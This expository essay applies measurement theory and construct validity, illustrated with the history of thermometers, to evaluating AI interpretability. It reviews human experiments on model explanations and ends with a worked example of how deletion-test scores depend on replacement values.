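*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recommends these methods to computer scientists. A construct is a property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns it into something measurable. Every operationalisation relies on assumptions, and if these are wrong, the numbers won't match the construct.

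Jacobs and Wallach start with height, because even this takes some assumptions to measure. If someone measures a person several times with a ruler, the nth reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. But averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The average of a million such reports would still be wrong, and more wrong for men. The tester also has to decide what counts as height. A designer planning a kitchen for a wheelchair user needs the sitting height, however accurate the standing height is.

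Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure. The simplest method is to use income as a proxy, but an artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income suggests. The income figure can also be wrong. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window, so someone who received monthly pay of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Better payroll data would correct that error, but income would still understate the artist's status.

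Tests of interpretability can have both random and systematic errors. Suppose a hospital measures how well radiologists understand its AI aid for reading X-rays by asking them to predict its outputs. Some will make careless mistakes, which mostly average out with enough participants. But if the aid is nearly always right, radiologists who don't understand it can still predict its outputs by diagnosing the patients themselves, and adding participants won't correct this error.

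Psychologists made a similar mistake with empathy. Many studies measured it by how well a judge who had briefly observed someone could predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he sees anybody. A high score therefore wasn't evidence that he understood the particular person he had observed.

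### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose school district scored his effectiveness from his students' test results. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were probably measuring something else.

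Reliability isn't enough, since a ruler that starts at the wrong mark gives the same wrong answer every time. A measurement also needs construct validity, which means that it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds and treat each as a matter of degree. The questions below apply these kinds to a test meant to show how well each type of heatmap helps radiologists understand the aid. In the test, radiologists see X-rays with heatmaps and predict the aid's outputs.

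| Kind of validity | What it requires | Question about the heatmap test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | Do ordinary heatmaps score higher than scrambled ones? |
| Content | The test covers the whole construct and nothing else | Is there more to understanding the aid than predicting its outputs? |
| Convergent | The results agree with established measures of the same construct | Do the same heatmaps win when radiologists have to say what would reverse an output? |
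| Discriminant | The results don't follow unrelated constructs | Do scores stay the same if a designer only makes the colours more attractive? |
| Predictive | The results predict related things that the test leaves out | Do the winning heatmaps help radiologists catch more mistakes at work? |
| Hypothesis | The results support credible theories about the construct | Do scores fall as the aid gets more complicated? |
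| Consequential | Using the results has acceptable effects | If hospitals buy the aid that scores best, will vendors make aids more predictable but less accurate? |

Face validity is necessary but easy to achieve. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) recall in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that early saliency maps seemed convincing until researchers got similar-looking maps from networks with random weights.

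Convergent validity is hard to establish for interpretability because it requires an already validated measure to compare against. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two poor measures creates a false sense of security. Two tools that count arrests as crimes will tend to agree about who is dangerous, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Similarly, two tests of an X-ray aid could agree because radiologists can pass both by diagnosing the patients themselves.

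Testers can use these checks before they have a complete definition. Some US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a proxy for their medical needs. Researchers found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not in comparable health. Patients with less access to care had cost less in the past, whatever their needs. The researchers could tell that cost was a bad proxy without an exact definition of medical need. They only had to be sure of a few things about it, such as that it depends on how ill someone is.

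### Contested constructs

Measuring a construct is harder when people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which may conflict. ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS can't be fair in both senses. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides meant different things by fairness, rather than measuring the same thing differently, and choosing between those meanings is a choice between values.

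Some traditions in measurement theory require everyone to agree on one understanding of a construct before anyone measures it. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical, because people often need to measure contested constructs. They ask only that testers state which understanding they are measuring, since otherwise nobody can meaningfully compare the results.

The argument is about fairness. Extending it to interpretability is an inference, but it seems reasonable because the pathologists and physicists who tried to settle the vocabulary in 2026 would classify the same heatmap differently. If one laboratory tests whether users can predict a model and another tests whether they can connect it to known physics, a method could pass the first test and fail the second even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

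Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about aggressiveness. If one psychologist uses the word only for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't.

This objection applies much less to a hospital that reports only how many mistakes its radiologists caught. Cronbach and Meehl allow for this kind of test. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but can still use a block test if it predicts something he does care about. If a questionnaire correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, nobody has to interpret the result. Questions of construct validity arise when someone claims the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety.

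People usually make such claims because they want to predict something they haven't tested. A counsellor may need to know how a student will cope with a situation for which nobody has data, and would then have to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. The hospital would be in the same position if it wanted to use its results to choose explanations for a different aid, and Doshi-Velez and Kim need the construct for the same reason.

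### How thermometers improved

Needing a construct is different from needing a precise definition of it. Cronbach and Meehl write that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is", and expect to learn what it is by discovering the laws that involve it. They compare it to temperature, which people measured with increasing accuracy long before they had the modern theory of heat.

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the 2004 book of that name by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, explains why temperature was difficult to measure. We can't observe temperature (X) directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the volume of a liquid (Y). This requires a law relating the two, X = f(Y). But to discover the law, we would have to compare volumes with temperatures, which we don't know until we have a thermometer.

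Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had marked those points as 0 and 100, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. At a calculated 40 degrees on his scale, where water boiled at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury seemed best, but De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton and others rejected this assumption, and nobody could settle the question without a reliable thermometer.

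In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that didn't depend on a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5°C and mercury in another read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C. Regnault had to assume only that an object has one temperature at a time. He was also lucky, because two types of thermometer could each have passed and still disagreed with each other.

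Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each stage builds on the one before and may then correct it. People first trusted thermoscopes, which show whether something is getting warmer but have no numbers, because the instruments mostly agreed with touch. Later, when the two disagreed, people trusted the instruments instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* says that, on this account, scientists can't answer "what is quantity X?" and "what counts as a measurement of quantity X?" separately, so they work out the answers together.

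Cronbach and Meehl think intelligence tests developed in the same way. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would look for whatever had misled the teachers or held the child back.

Researchers could apply Regnault's test to interpretability now. They could make two versions of the heatmap test with different X-rays, give each version to a different group of radiologists from the same hospitals, and see whether both versions rank the heatmaps in the same order.

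But Regnault's assumption of a single value doesn't carry over easily to interpretability. Understanding varies between people, so researchers would have to specify the user before they could expect one answer. Temperature is also a favourable example, because we know in hindsight that the different thermometers were measuring one property, which the method didn't guarantee.

Thomas Kuhn wrote that the road from scientific law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction", meaning that scientists seldom discover laws by measuring first. Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight initially conflicted with some of the best available measurements, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law was right. If interpretability is more like chemical composition than temperature, researchers may need a good theory before they can tell which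 of their tests are faulty.

### Bridgman's operationalism

In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed avoiding the circle by treating the procedure for measuring a property as its definition, so that nobody has to define the property first. He wrote that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". The length of a table is whatever we get by laying a ruler along it. We measure the distance to the moon by timing light, so strictly speaking that is a different concept, which philosophers sometimes write as "length-2". On this view, a researcher who counts the rules in a list is measuring interpretability-1, and one who asks people to predict outputs is measuring interpretability-2.

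Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the usual objections to defining a concept by the procedure that measures it. Donald Gillies pointed out that such a definition makes every procedure automatically valid, so we could never ask whether the number of rules is a good measure of interpretability. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly. If the hospital gave its radiologists three minutes for each X-ray instead of two, it would be measuring something new, and the results from one time limit could not support the results from the other.

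Bridgman's position is more useful as a warning than as a theory of meaning. He allowed scientists to use one name for several procedures if the results agree wherever more than one procedure applies. But he thought experiments had to establish that agreement, and that having a single word was no reason to assume it. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools they could revise as they learned more.

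His warning matters most when researchers extend a measure to new cases. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns that would boil a thermometer's mercury and melt its glass. He measured how much pieces of clay shrank, and later linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of silver, which he could measure in ranges that overlapped with both. This gave an implausible 21,877°F for his air furnace. Even so, people had good reason to think he was measuring temperature, because burning more fuel makes a kiln hotter, just as it does a kettle.

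Interpretability researchers face a similar gap between small models and large ones. A test in which people step through a rule list won't work on a language model. To claim that a second test measures the same property in large models, researchers would have to try both tests on models of intermediate size and see whether the results agree.

### Nomological networks

Cronbach and Meehl's alternative to operationalism is the nomological network, a web of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so its meaning is vague if the network is vague. Researchers make the meaning more exact by adding and testing connections.

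Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should draw up such a network before they build a benchmark. His example is reasoning in language models. He would borrow a theory of human abilities in which reasoning combines narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and is related to other abilities. Under this theory, models with high reasoning scores should also score well on working memory, and reasoning scores should be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then check these predictions against the scores of many models. If the scores conflict with the predictions, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

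Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the property exists and causes differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too hard to establish for language models. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives researchers little help in working out what they are measuring.

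Freiesleben doesn't discuss how to test explanations, and his proposal would be harder to follow for those tests, partly because researchers have no mature theory of interpretability to draw on. He notes that it is easy to run one more benchmark on the same language model. Most tests of explanations, however, need people, who are expensive and get tired.

Cronbach and Meehl accept that a new construct may start with few connections and little theory behind it, provided that researchers state their expectations clearly enough for others to reject them. For interpretability, the first expectations could fit in a few sentences. For example, explanations that help people predict a model's behavior should also help them notice when it relies on something irrelevant, and making an explanation more persuasive without adding information should improve neither ability.

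Writing these down is worthwhile even if some turn out to be false. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that psychologists who measure happiness often avoid theorising about it and rely on respondents' everyday beliefs. In her view, this turns validation into a narrow technical exercise. Researchers who only ask participants whether they found a system explainable run the same risk.

### One property or several

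Researchers could use a network, like Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix, to find out whether "interpretability" refers to one property. Sühr and colleagues give the standard model that psychologists use to relate a test score to a hidden property:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on test i, ξ is the amount of the hidden property, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the score depends on the property. In psychology each score is for one person, but for interpretability it should be an explanation method's average score over the people who used it. Otherwise the tests might correlate only because careful participants do well on all of them.

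If one property accounts for the scores on all the tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the property. Suppose researchers score many explanation methods on four tests, with loadings of 0.9 for predicting outputs, 0.8 for saying what would reverse an output, 0.7 for catching mistakes and 0.6 for detecting bias. The table compares the correlations they should find if all four tests measure one property with those expected if the first two measure one property and the last two measure another, unrelated one.

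| Pair of tests | One property | Two unrelated properties |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting and reversing | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Catching mistakes and detecting bias | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Predicting and catching mistakes | 0.63 | 0 |
| Predicting and detecting bias | 0.54 | 0 |
| Reversing and catching mistakes | 0.56 | 0 |
| Reversing and detecting bias | 0.48 | 0 |

A researcher who ran only the first two tests would get 0.72 either way and might wrongly conclude that interpretability is a single property. The tests therefore need to differ as much as possible. Negative correlations between the groups would be even clearer evidence of several properties, because explanations that did better in one respect would tend to do worse in another.

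Noise can produce low correlations between tests, so low correlations alone don't show that there are several properties. If each of two tests correlates at only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, the correlation between them should be no more than about 0.5, even if they measure the same thing. If a test's results don't agree at all when it is repeated, they are no evidence of how many properties there are.

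High correlations can also mislead, because all four tests might give higher scores to explanations of accurate models, and what they all measure could then be the model's accuracy. The tests must also treat different kinds of explanation alike, which Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance. For example, a strict time limit could give written explanations lower scores than heatmaps that are no easier to understand.

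Interpretability may be both one property and several. In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben borrows, reasoning and memory are separate, but they correlate because both depend on a general factor. If interpretability has the same structure, a general score would be informative but would leave out a lot.

Researchers would need to compare many more methods than they usually do to estimate the correlation precisely. With six methods, the number of heatmap methods in Colin and colleagues' experiment, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. With 50 methods, the range would be about 0.26 to 0.68.

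If interpretability turns out to be several properties, averaging them into one score would hide differences that matter to users. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think concepts such as poverty are too varied to measure on a single scale without losing some of their meaning. They recommend a set of indicators, or different measures for different purposes.

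## What experiments with people have found

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues at Microsoft tested several outcomes separately without first settling what interpretability is. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), they argue that it is a latent property, which people can infer but cannot directly vary or measure. Designers can vary things that may affect it, such as the number of features a model uses or whether users can see its internals. Testers can then measure things it may affect, such as how well people predict the model's outputs. On this view, what counts as interpretable should depend on how people behave rather than on what designers find intuitive.

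They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

### The apartment-price experiments

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear model. They saw eight features of each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The small version of the model used only two of them:

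predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. The large version kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. Each version explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded prediction for each one. Everyone with a model therefore saw the same apartments and predictions. The model's presentation differed only in whether it used two features or eight and whether its coefficients (the weights) were visible.

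The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, for which they learned the real prices, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The researchers calculated three distances:

- simulation error, |m − uₘ|, where m is the model's prediction and uₘ is the participant's guess at it
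- deviation, |m − uₐ|, where uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the sale price
- prediction error, |a − uₐ|, where a is the actual sale price

Suppose the model predicts $1 million for an apartment that sold for $950,000. A participant who guessed that the model would predict $1.2 million, and then estimated the price at $900,000, has a simulation error of $200,000, a deviation of $100,000 and a prediction error of $50,000.

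The table gives the averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Presentation | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
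| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People were clearly best at guessing a model's predictions when the model was small and its coefficients were visible. Seeing the large model's coefficients did not help, and may have made the guesses worse.

The researchers also expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely than the large, hidden one, but found no significant difference. Following the small model would have made people's estimates more accurate, because its average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, well below that of any group. Having a model greatly improved people's estimates, but being able to see inside it did not improve them further.

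The researchers chose odd layouts for the last two apartments to exploit the large weight on bathrooms. One was a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The small model predicted about $1.2 million for it and the large one about $1.1 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. Both models predicted about $1.5 million for it.

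The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people notice such mistakes, although their registered hypothesis left the direction open. Instead, participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment, by a small margin of about a fifth of a standard deviation. For the two-bathroom apartment, participants with a model did worse than those without one, and those who saw the coefficients were further from the true price than those who didn't.

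In the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices by ten, in case New York's property prices had confused people, and recruited 750 new participants. The pattern was the same, and the effect of visible coefficients on the three-bathroom apartment grew to about a third of a standard deviation.

### Testing for information overload

The researchers suspected two causes. The coefficients might have distracted people from the apartment, so they overlooked its strange layout. People might also have anchored on the last number they had entered, their guess at the model's prediction. Anyone who could simulate the small model well would have entered a high number for the three-bathroom apartment and might then have stayed near it.

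In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This allowed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to calculate the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average did not differ significantly between the small, visible model and the large, hidden one. It also made no detectable difference whether the predictions came labelled as a model's or as a human expert's.

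This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. That fits both suspected explanations, because they had already looked at each apartment without distraction, and the earlier number on their screen was their own estimate.

In a pilot version of this experiment, participants gave a first estimate for one apartment, saw the model's prediction, and then went on to the next. Those with the small, visible model began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the model's rule and were using it.

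The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, used only the small model and dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Some participants saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, participants who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Nobody had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, estimates improved and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant.

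Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take the message's effect as support for information overload, and it is reasonable evidence. But for one of the two unusual apartments, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message seems to have only about halved the difference. The study also didn't measure attention directly. The coefficients may instead have made a bad price look justified, since anyone could check that three bathrooms at $350,000 each add $1,050,000, and a warning would help in that case too.

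### Why a single score would have misled

The small model with visible coefficients would have ranked first on a test of whether people could predict the model, but hiding the coefficients would have scored better on a test of whether people corrected large mistakes. An average of the two scores might have been close to neutral, and a buyer would not have learned from it that the model was easy to predict and its mistakes were easy to miss.

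This result doesn't prove that interpretability is two properties. The experiment tested only four presentations of the model, far too few to estimate how the two outcomes correlate, and the large, visible version did badly on both. Someone who defines interpretability as simulatability can consistently say that the small, visible model was more interpretable but that this didn't make people more alert. Someone else can reply that catching mistakes depends mostly on attention and was never a measure of interpretability.

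The measurements would be the same under either definition, but the experimenters needed an exact definition of each outcome, and even "catching mistakes" covered more than one task. They had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, noticing that it added $350,000 per bathroom, and constructing an apartment to exploit this. Visible coefficients helped experts who were looking for faults in advance, but hindered laypeople who were pricing one apartment at a time. A bank could therefore reasonably want visible coefficients in a model for its auditors but not in one for its customers.

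### Other tests of length and form

Isaac Lage and colleagues tested a different kind of model, the decision set, which is a collection of if–then rules. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, laypeople's ability to simulate the models in this study depended on both the size of the model and the number of cognitive chunks, or intermediate concepts a reader has to keep in mind. Counting rules would therefore capture only part of the difficulty.

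*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* reports an experiment in which 796 people compared models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. Each participant saw ten pairs of bar charts showing which features mattered in two models' predictions, and for each pair chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The experimenters had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

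The study treats the ability to interpret as a hidden quantity, and infers it with a method from educational testing. In simplified form:

probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability + easiness + other factors))

Each participant has an ability and each comparison has an easiness. The other factors include the type of explanation and the participant's education. If those other factors are zero, a participant with an ability of 0.5 has a 50% chance of getting a comparison with an easiness of −0.5 right, and a participant with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance.

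One group received a placebo, a chart with random importance scores. The "sparse" data included eight extra features, most of them categories. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Ridge and lasso are two kinds of linear model. Ridge did best on the dense data and worst on the sparse data, so simpler models did not reliably produce better choices. The placebo group should have been right about half the time, but scored 60.2% on the sparse data. This may be because the screen showed each model's error on the listing, and always picking the model with the smaller error gave the right answer in six of the ten sparse comparisons. On the sparse data, SHAP seems to have added 19.5 percentage points over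 a coin toss, but it added only 9.3 over the placebo.

The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect. This conflicts less with the apartment experiments than it seems to, because the participants were choosing the more accurate model instead of simulating one. It still weakens the case for using simulatability as a general proxy for usefulness. The "ability to interpret" is open to the objection that Cronbach and Meehl raised about test scores. It covers whatever makes a person good at these comparisons, which could include knowing some statistics or liking puzzles, and the study can't separate these sources, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

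Colin and colleagues, whose heatmap experiment appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, also guarded against a placebo effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a control group that saw maps highlighting visually striking parts of each image but conveying nothing about the model. In the task with huskies and wolves, participants couldn't do well just by identifying the animals, because the model often relied on the background. Even with these safeguards, some heatmaps helped on two of the three image problems.

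### What people report and what they do

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, proposed a widely used satisfaction scale. Users rate how much they agree with statements such as that an explanation is detailed enough or that they now understand how the system works. Such questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat. Suh and colleagues found papers that used a much cruder test, asking participants to compare a new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

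People's ratings of a model often don't match how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported 0.25 points more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the small, visible model than in the large, hidden one, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

The disagreement can also go the other way. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of an experiment with 288 people, reports that participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other kinds. Yet in at least some conditions, these explanations increased participants' reliance on the AI and reduced their mental effort, which the difficulty ratings alone would not have shown.

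Experience doesn't necessarily make people better judges of their own understanding. Kalff and Simbeck (2025) studied human resources managers using a system that recommends job candidates. Those who knew more about AI rated the versions with explanations as more useful and transparent, but their objective understanding was lower.

In a 2020 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people's opinions did not predict how well they performed on real decision tasks. Results on proxy tasks, in which participants predict what the AI will say, did not predict it either. One reason to distrust ratings of understanding is that people tend to overestimate how well they know how something works, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth.

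Questionnaires are still the right way to test some claims. If a hospital wants to know whether doctors will agree to use a system, or whether patients feel the system has treated them with respect, the hospital has to ask them. Problems arise when researchers use satisfaction as evidence of understanding, or understanding as evidence of better decisions.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The apartment experiments are several years old and used a very simple model. More recent work mostly supports their general lesson, that improving one outcome doesn't necessarily improve others. It gives less support to their more surprising result, that seeing inside a model makes people worse at catching its errors.

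The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles about classification tasks. People who had an AI's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But most of that benefit came from the prediction. People who also saw an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations, or about four percentiles, better than people who saw the prediction alone.

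The small average benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from how it assigned participants to groups. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects. Results varied between studies, so explanations could help in some settings and do harm in others even though the average effect is small.

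In the apartment experiments, visible coefficients helped people most at predicting the model's output. The meta-analysis excluded studies in which people make such predictions, so it can't show whether that benefit is common. Its results still mean that designers can't assume an explanation will improve people's decisions.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, offer one reason why explanations may add so little, which is that people may not read them closely. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and chose again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text showing how much each feature had counted towards the suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick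 the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

The participants had not simply stopped trying. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, and those who answered quickly did about as well as those who took longer. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

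When the AI disagreed with people, text and bar charts made them much more likely to change their minds, although highlighting that conveyed the same information had no clear effect. This would be useful if people changed their minds mainly when the AI was right. Among participants with no experience of AI who saw text, 77% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Those with experience did somewhat better, at 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues had designed the study to answer other questions and analysed these patterns afterwards, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they still suggest that persuasion should not be counted as understanding.

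Explanations written by language models might do better, since people can read them without training. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

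| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the gain was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose far more, though some of that could come from considering a question a second time. Language models playing the participants improved by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average, so they were a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

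The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations worked when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. They did little when the second question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, and a plausible but irrelevant detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. The effect also varied by question type, with accuracy rising by six points when the second question included extra facts and falling by two when GPT-3.5 had written it. If Hong and Roth had used only one type, they might have reported a benefit or none, depending on the type.

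### Who took part, and in what

Most of these participants were laypeople working online for a few minutes. The apartment experiments recruited from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so nobody lost money by overvaluing an apartment. Someone buying a home would probably look more closely at a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, with or without a red message.

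Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also list features of their models that might have affected the results. People could have distrusted the small model because it ignored six visible facts. The large model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which corrected for the bedrooms and bathrooms it had already counted but could look like a mistake. This is another example of the suppressor problem, and it might have made people wary of an otherwise sound model.

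Artificial tasks give experimenters control that is hard to achieve with real patients or loans. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify invented time series so that nobody could rely on expertise or a trained eye, and so that the experimenters could set exactly how correct each explanation was. But an explanation may matter most when it connects with something the user already knows, and participants in a task like this have no such knowledge to draw on.

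Studies with professionals have had mixed results. In experiments by Amarasinghe's and Oliveira e Silva's groups, explanations didn't reliably make fraud analysts more accurate. Radiologists did better with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but the diagnoses that came with it were also more often right. Short experiments also show little about what people learn from months of use. Haag left out studies that gave explanations after one task to help with the next, so the small average effect applies only to explanations meant to help with the current decision. A doctor who slowly learns where a system tends to fail might benefit more.

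## Whether automatic scores can replace people and tasks

Researchers mostly measure the quality of explanations with formal proxies because these are much cheaper than experiments with people. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) found only three publications that reported human evaluations for models that combine text with images or other data.

The lack of a settled definition is likely to do the most harm when automatic scores replace people and tasks. Radiologists in an experiment can object that the task has little to do with their work, but a formula gives a score to any explanation, even a useless one.

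### How a deletion test works

Many of these scores are meant to measure faithfulness, and the deletion test is among the most popular. An explanation method ranks the parts of a model's input by importance. The tester removes the highest-ranked part and records the model's output, then removes the second, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a low average output is a good score. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the parts back, highest-ranked first.

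Most models can't run with an input missing, so the tester has to replace it with a value such as zero or an average. This choice can determine which method scores best.

Suppose a lender's model calculates a risk score by adding 4 points for each missed payment, 3 for each recent loan application, 2 for each credit card and 1 for each $1,000 of debt. An applicant has one missed payment, two applications, four cards and $10,000 of debt, so she scores 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 28. The Saliency method ranks inputs by how much the score changes per unit, which puts missed payments first and debt last. The Gradient × Input method multiplies that rate by the applicant's own value, which reverses the order.

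The tester could replace each input with zero or with the value for a typical applicant, who has no missed payments, one application, three cards and $9,000 of debt.

| Replacement | Method | Risk score after each of the four removals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Saliency | 24, 18, 10, 0 | 13 |
| Zero | Gradient × Input | 18, 10, 4, 0 | 8 |
| Typical value | Saliency | 24, 21, 19, 18 | 20.5 |
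| Typical value | Gradient × Input | 27, 25, 22, 18 | 23 |

Gradient × Input ranks first when the replacement values are zeros, and Saliency ranks first when they are typical values. Both replacements are reasonable, but zeros suit the question of what the 28 points consist of, while typical values suit the question of why this applicant scored higher than most. A tester who keeps the software's default of zeros has chosen the first question, perhaps without noticing.

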